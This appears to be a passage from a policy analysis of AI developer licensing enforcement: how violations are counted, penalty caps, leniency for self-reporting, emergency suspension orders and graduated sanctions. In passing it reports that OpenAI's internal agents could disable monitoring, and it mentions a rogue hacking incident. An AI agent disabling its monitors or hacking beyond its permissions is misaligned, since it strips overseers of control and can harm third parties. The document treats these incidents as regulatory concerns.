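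The New York State Senate text doesn't specify how to count violations. If one transparency report lacks eleven required facts, the developer can argue that it failed only once to publish a "compliant document" and owes at most $1 million. If the facts were missing from eleven reports, it can argue that a violation is "subsequent" only after a court has ruled on an earlier one, which would limit the total to $11 million. The state would argue for $31 million.

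The penalty clause also applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk either, but the clause sets no fine for those that do.

California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation (Mondaq, *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models*, 2025), with no higher rate for repeat violations. Omitting the same fact from reports in California, New York and Illinois could lead to a separate case in each state, since each has its own law.

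The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill, would count each day a violation continues as a new violation. If a developer published eleven transparency reports without the required risk assessments and added them 200 days later, each day of the delay would count separately.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Highest total in the example |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $11 million |
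| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $31 million |
| US, FRONTIER Act (bill) | $1 million per violation per day | $2.2 billion |
| EU, AI Act | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | About $2 billion for a company that earns $17 billion every quarter |

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act sets the maximum fine for intentional or negligent violations, including incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information. Because the maximum depends on the company's size, it stays meaningful as revenues grow, and lawyers have less reason to argue about the number of violations.

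The penalty for a false disclosure statement is much lower, because the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts. New York's office can charge $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, so a developer that left an error uncorrected for 200 days would owe $200,000. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would owe $2 million for the same error.

The developer probably wouldn't pay both sets of penalties. Section 9 of the bill would stop states from imposing or enforcing new substantive obligations on developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting, though lawyers could argue about what "new" means. State attorneys general who opted in could enforce the federal rules instead, but a case by the US attorney general over the same violations would take priority.

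Fining by the day can produce absurd totals when nobody knew about the omission. The NRC can also impose daily fines, but it reserves them for companies that knew about a violation at severity level III or above and had a clear opportunity to correct it. An AI regulator should do the same. It should also count violations by filing, not by missing fact, so that a developer is not fined less for sending an empty page than for sending a detailed report with twelve gaps.

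### Should a developer that confesses pay less?

US aviation has offered limited immunity since the 1970s through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, even if the regulator later proves the violation. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or anyone the regulator has found in violation in the previous five years. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns.

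Removing names would achieve little with a dozen frontier developers, since the technical details would usually identify the company. Immunity from penalties would be more useful, but partial immunity may not be enough. Suppose the penalty for an omission is $1 million, halved for a developer that confesses, and the regulator has a 30% chance of finding the omission by itself. Confessing costs $500,000, while staying silent costs $300,000 on average, so a company that cared only about money would stay silent. If concealment raised the penalty to $3 million, silence would cost $900,000 on average and confessing would be cheaper.

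Inspectors will often have much less than a 30% chance of finding an omission, such as the 1.5% in the earlier example of one serious omission in a long log. At 1.5%, a company that stays silent would pay $15,000 on average under the ordinary penalty, while one that confesses would pay $100,000 even with a 90% discount. The penalty for an honest omission that a company reports should therefore usually be zero. A company that hides an omission should risk losing its licence, because a larger fine alone may not be enough to deter this.

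Neither New York's law nor the FRONTIER Act expressly reduces penalties for companies that self-report. A New York court could consider a prompt admission when judging severity, but a company can't rely on that. According to Mondaq, the policy group whose report influenced SB 53 made recommendations on reporting adverse events, so the subject had at least been raised with California's legislators.

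A company's candid disclosures can also become evidence in a lawsuit against it. California's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's October disclosure that its internal agents could disable monitoring, the Associated Press reported. The state may be right to sue, since disclosing a danger doesn't excuse a company for creating it. But another company's lawyers could reasonably advise it to publish less.

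The main objection to leniency is that it can reward delay. A developer could keep a tool secret while secrecy was commercially useful, then confess the week before an inspection. The aviation scheme's ten-day limit helps, because it runs from the violation or from the day the person became aware of it or should have. In the example, a developer that checks its filings every three months should have found the unreported tool by August, so a confession in November would come too late for immunity.

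Leniency should cover only the penalty. The developer would still have to correct the filing and switch off the tool if it was dangerous. It should also give up any profit it made from using the tool without approval, because otherwise it could still profit from waiting.

### Emergency orders and the right to a hearing

Information that a developer left out in good faith can still reveal a danger that the regulator has to stop. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An omission alone would not justify such an emergency order, so a developer that hid a less urgent danger would face only fines.

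The Secretary would begin with a provisional order. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem and respond, unless the danger was too urgent. If the Secretary served the order on 1 March 2027, it would work as follows:

- The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing.
- The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days, so by 10 April at the latest. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order and give the developer the information behind it.
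- The provisional order lapses by 15 April unless a final order replaces it.
- A final order issued that day lasts until 14 July. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with new findings each time.

Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. By default, an order would also cover modified copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid it by retraining the model and changing its name.

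US law already limits how an agency takes away a licence. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires written notice and a chance to comply first, except when the licensee acted wilfully or public health, interest or safety requires faster action. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court let New York suspend a racehorse trainer for 15 days without a prior hearing after a horse failed a drug test, but held that the state had to hold a prompt one afterwards. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), it held that defendants have a right to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties for fraud. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids that problem, because the attorney general would have to sue for penalties in court.

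The bill's procedure for emergency orders is less independent. The Secretary, a political appointee, would issue the order, choose the hearing officer and decide the outcome. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but could ignore the advice. Courts could not review a provisional order, except on constitutional claims, until the Secretary issued a final one. A hostile Secretary could therefore shut down a company's main model for 45 days and let the order lapse without a judge deciding whether it was justified. By comparison, Anthropic's models were subject to export controls for 18 days in June 2026.

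The U.S. House text contains some protection against political abuse. The Secretary would have to send every order to Congress within three days and publish final orders, though with redactions. The section would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if an official restricted a model on that ground in any other way. But an official who gave a different reason, such as export control, could argue that the section didn't apply. Congress should let an independent judge review provisional orders within days and apply the exclusivity rule to every safety-based restriction, whatever reason the official gives.

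### When revocation is too drastic to be believed

A regulator with the power to revoke a licence might be afraid to use it, because withdrawing a leading model would hurt hospitals, software firms and other customers who had done nothing wrong. One judge in the WOKO case made a similar point about the station, writing that the FCC's order "punishes the innocent equally with the guilty". If a developer believes the regulator will never revoke its licence, the threat won't make it file on time.

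Smaller sanctions that officials use regularly are more credible. The NRC took 71 escalated enforcement actions against companies and individuals in 2025 and 73 in 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC annual enforcement report shows slight decline in escalated enforcement actions* (2026). The NRC also tries not to set fines so high that they put a company out of business or leave it unable to operate safely. It uses orders when it wants to stop an activity.

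AI regulators have a good intermediate option, because most models run on the developer's own servers. The Office can order the developer to return to the last approved version, which lets customers keep using the model while officials examine the new version. This won't work if the old version has a serious flaw or the developer has released the weights. The Office can also switch off one tool or exclude one class of customers.

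| What the Office finds | Usual response |
|---|---|
| An honest mistake that wouldn't have changed the decision | Correction and a written record |
| An honest mistake, but the Office would have added conditions | Add the conditions now, with a penalty if the developer is slow to meet them |
| An honest mistake, but the Office would have refused approval | Return to the last approved version until the Office decides on a new application |
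| Careless disregard | The same remedy as for an honest mistake, plus a penalty and an outside check of the filing process |
| Deliberate concealment, even of a minor fact | A higher penalty, new people in charge of filings, and suspension if the Office can't trust the other filings |
| Repeated concealment, or refusal to obey an order | Revocation, with time for customers to move if the danger allows |

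The NRC lets an operator restore the baseline after an unapproved change by either promptly evaluating the plant as it now is or starting to return it to what the safety report describes. An AI developer should have the same choice, but an undisclosed tool should stay off until the Office approves it. Otherwise a developer could get a new tool into use by not mentioning it.

A licence could include these rules in a clause:

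> When the Office finds an omission, the licensee must preserve all related records, correct the filing and search for similar omissions. The Office must record what it would have decided on the full facts, and whether the licensee acted honestly, carelessly or deliberately. Each filing with a material omission is one violation. Each further day counts as another violation only if the licensee knew of the omission and could have corrected it. The Office must waive the penalty for an omission that was neither careless nor deliberate if the licensee reports it within ten working days after it discovered or should have discovered it, and before the Office asks about it. The Office may order the licensee to return to an approved version or to suspend a tool, a use or a class of customers. It must first give written notice and a chance to respond, unless delay would endanger the public. An independent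 adjudicator must hear any challenge to an urgent order within ten days. The Office may revoke the licence only for deliberate concealment, or if lesser orders have failed or could not protect the public.

Because paragraph 4 includes the words "should have discovered", a developer that avoided looking for omissions does not get immunity. Paragraph 6 allows revocation after an honest omission only when no milder measure would protect the public.

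### Enforcement up to December 2026

The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027, and press reports up to early December 2026 mention no penalty under SB 53. California's November case against OpenAI relies on older laws against public nuisance and unfair competition. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the state wants $2,500 per violation, secure testing environments and monitoring systems. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices the state calls risky.

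The counting rule could matter even more here than under the AI laws. If a court counted each of about 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be about $200,000. If it instead counted each of a million users who received a misleading safety promise, the penalty would be $2.5 billion. The claim for profits and the proposed changes to OpenAI's testing don't depend on that count.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is using its general powers too. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that the FTC had also requested marketing materials. Later that month it demanded testimony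 from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

With both the marketing and the incident records, FTC staff can compare what the companies told customers with what their engineers knew. This could expose a half-truth about safety. But a subpoena is a request for evidence, not a finding that a company broke the law. The FTC also has no approved baseline for these models, so its staff will have to use advertisements and privacy policies to work out what each company promised.
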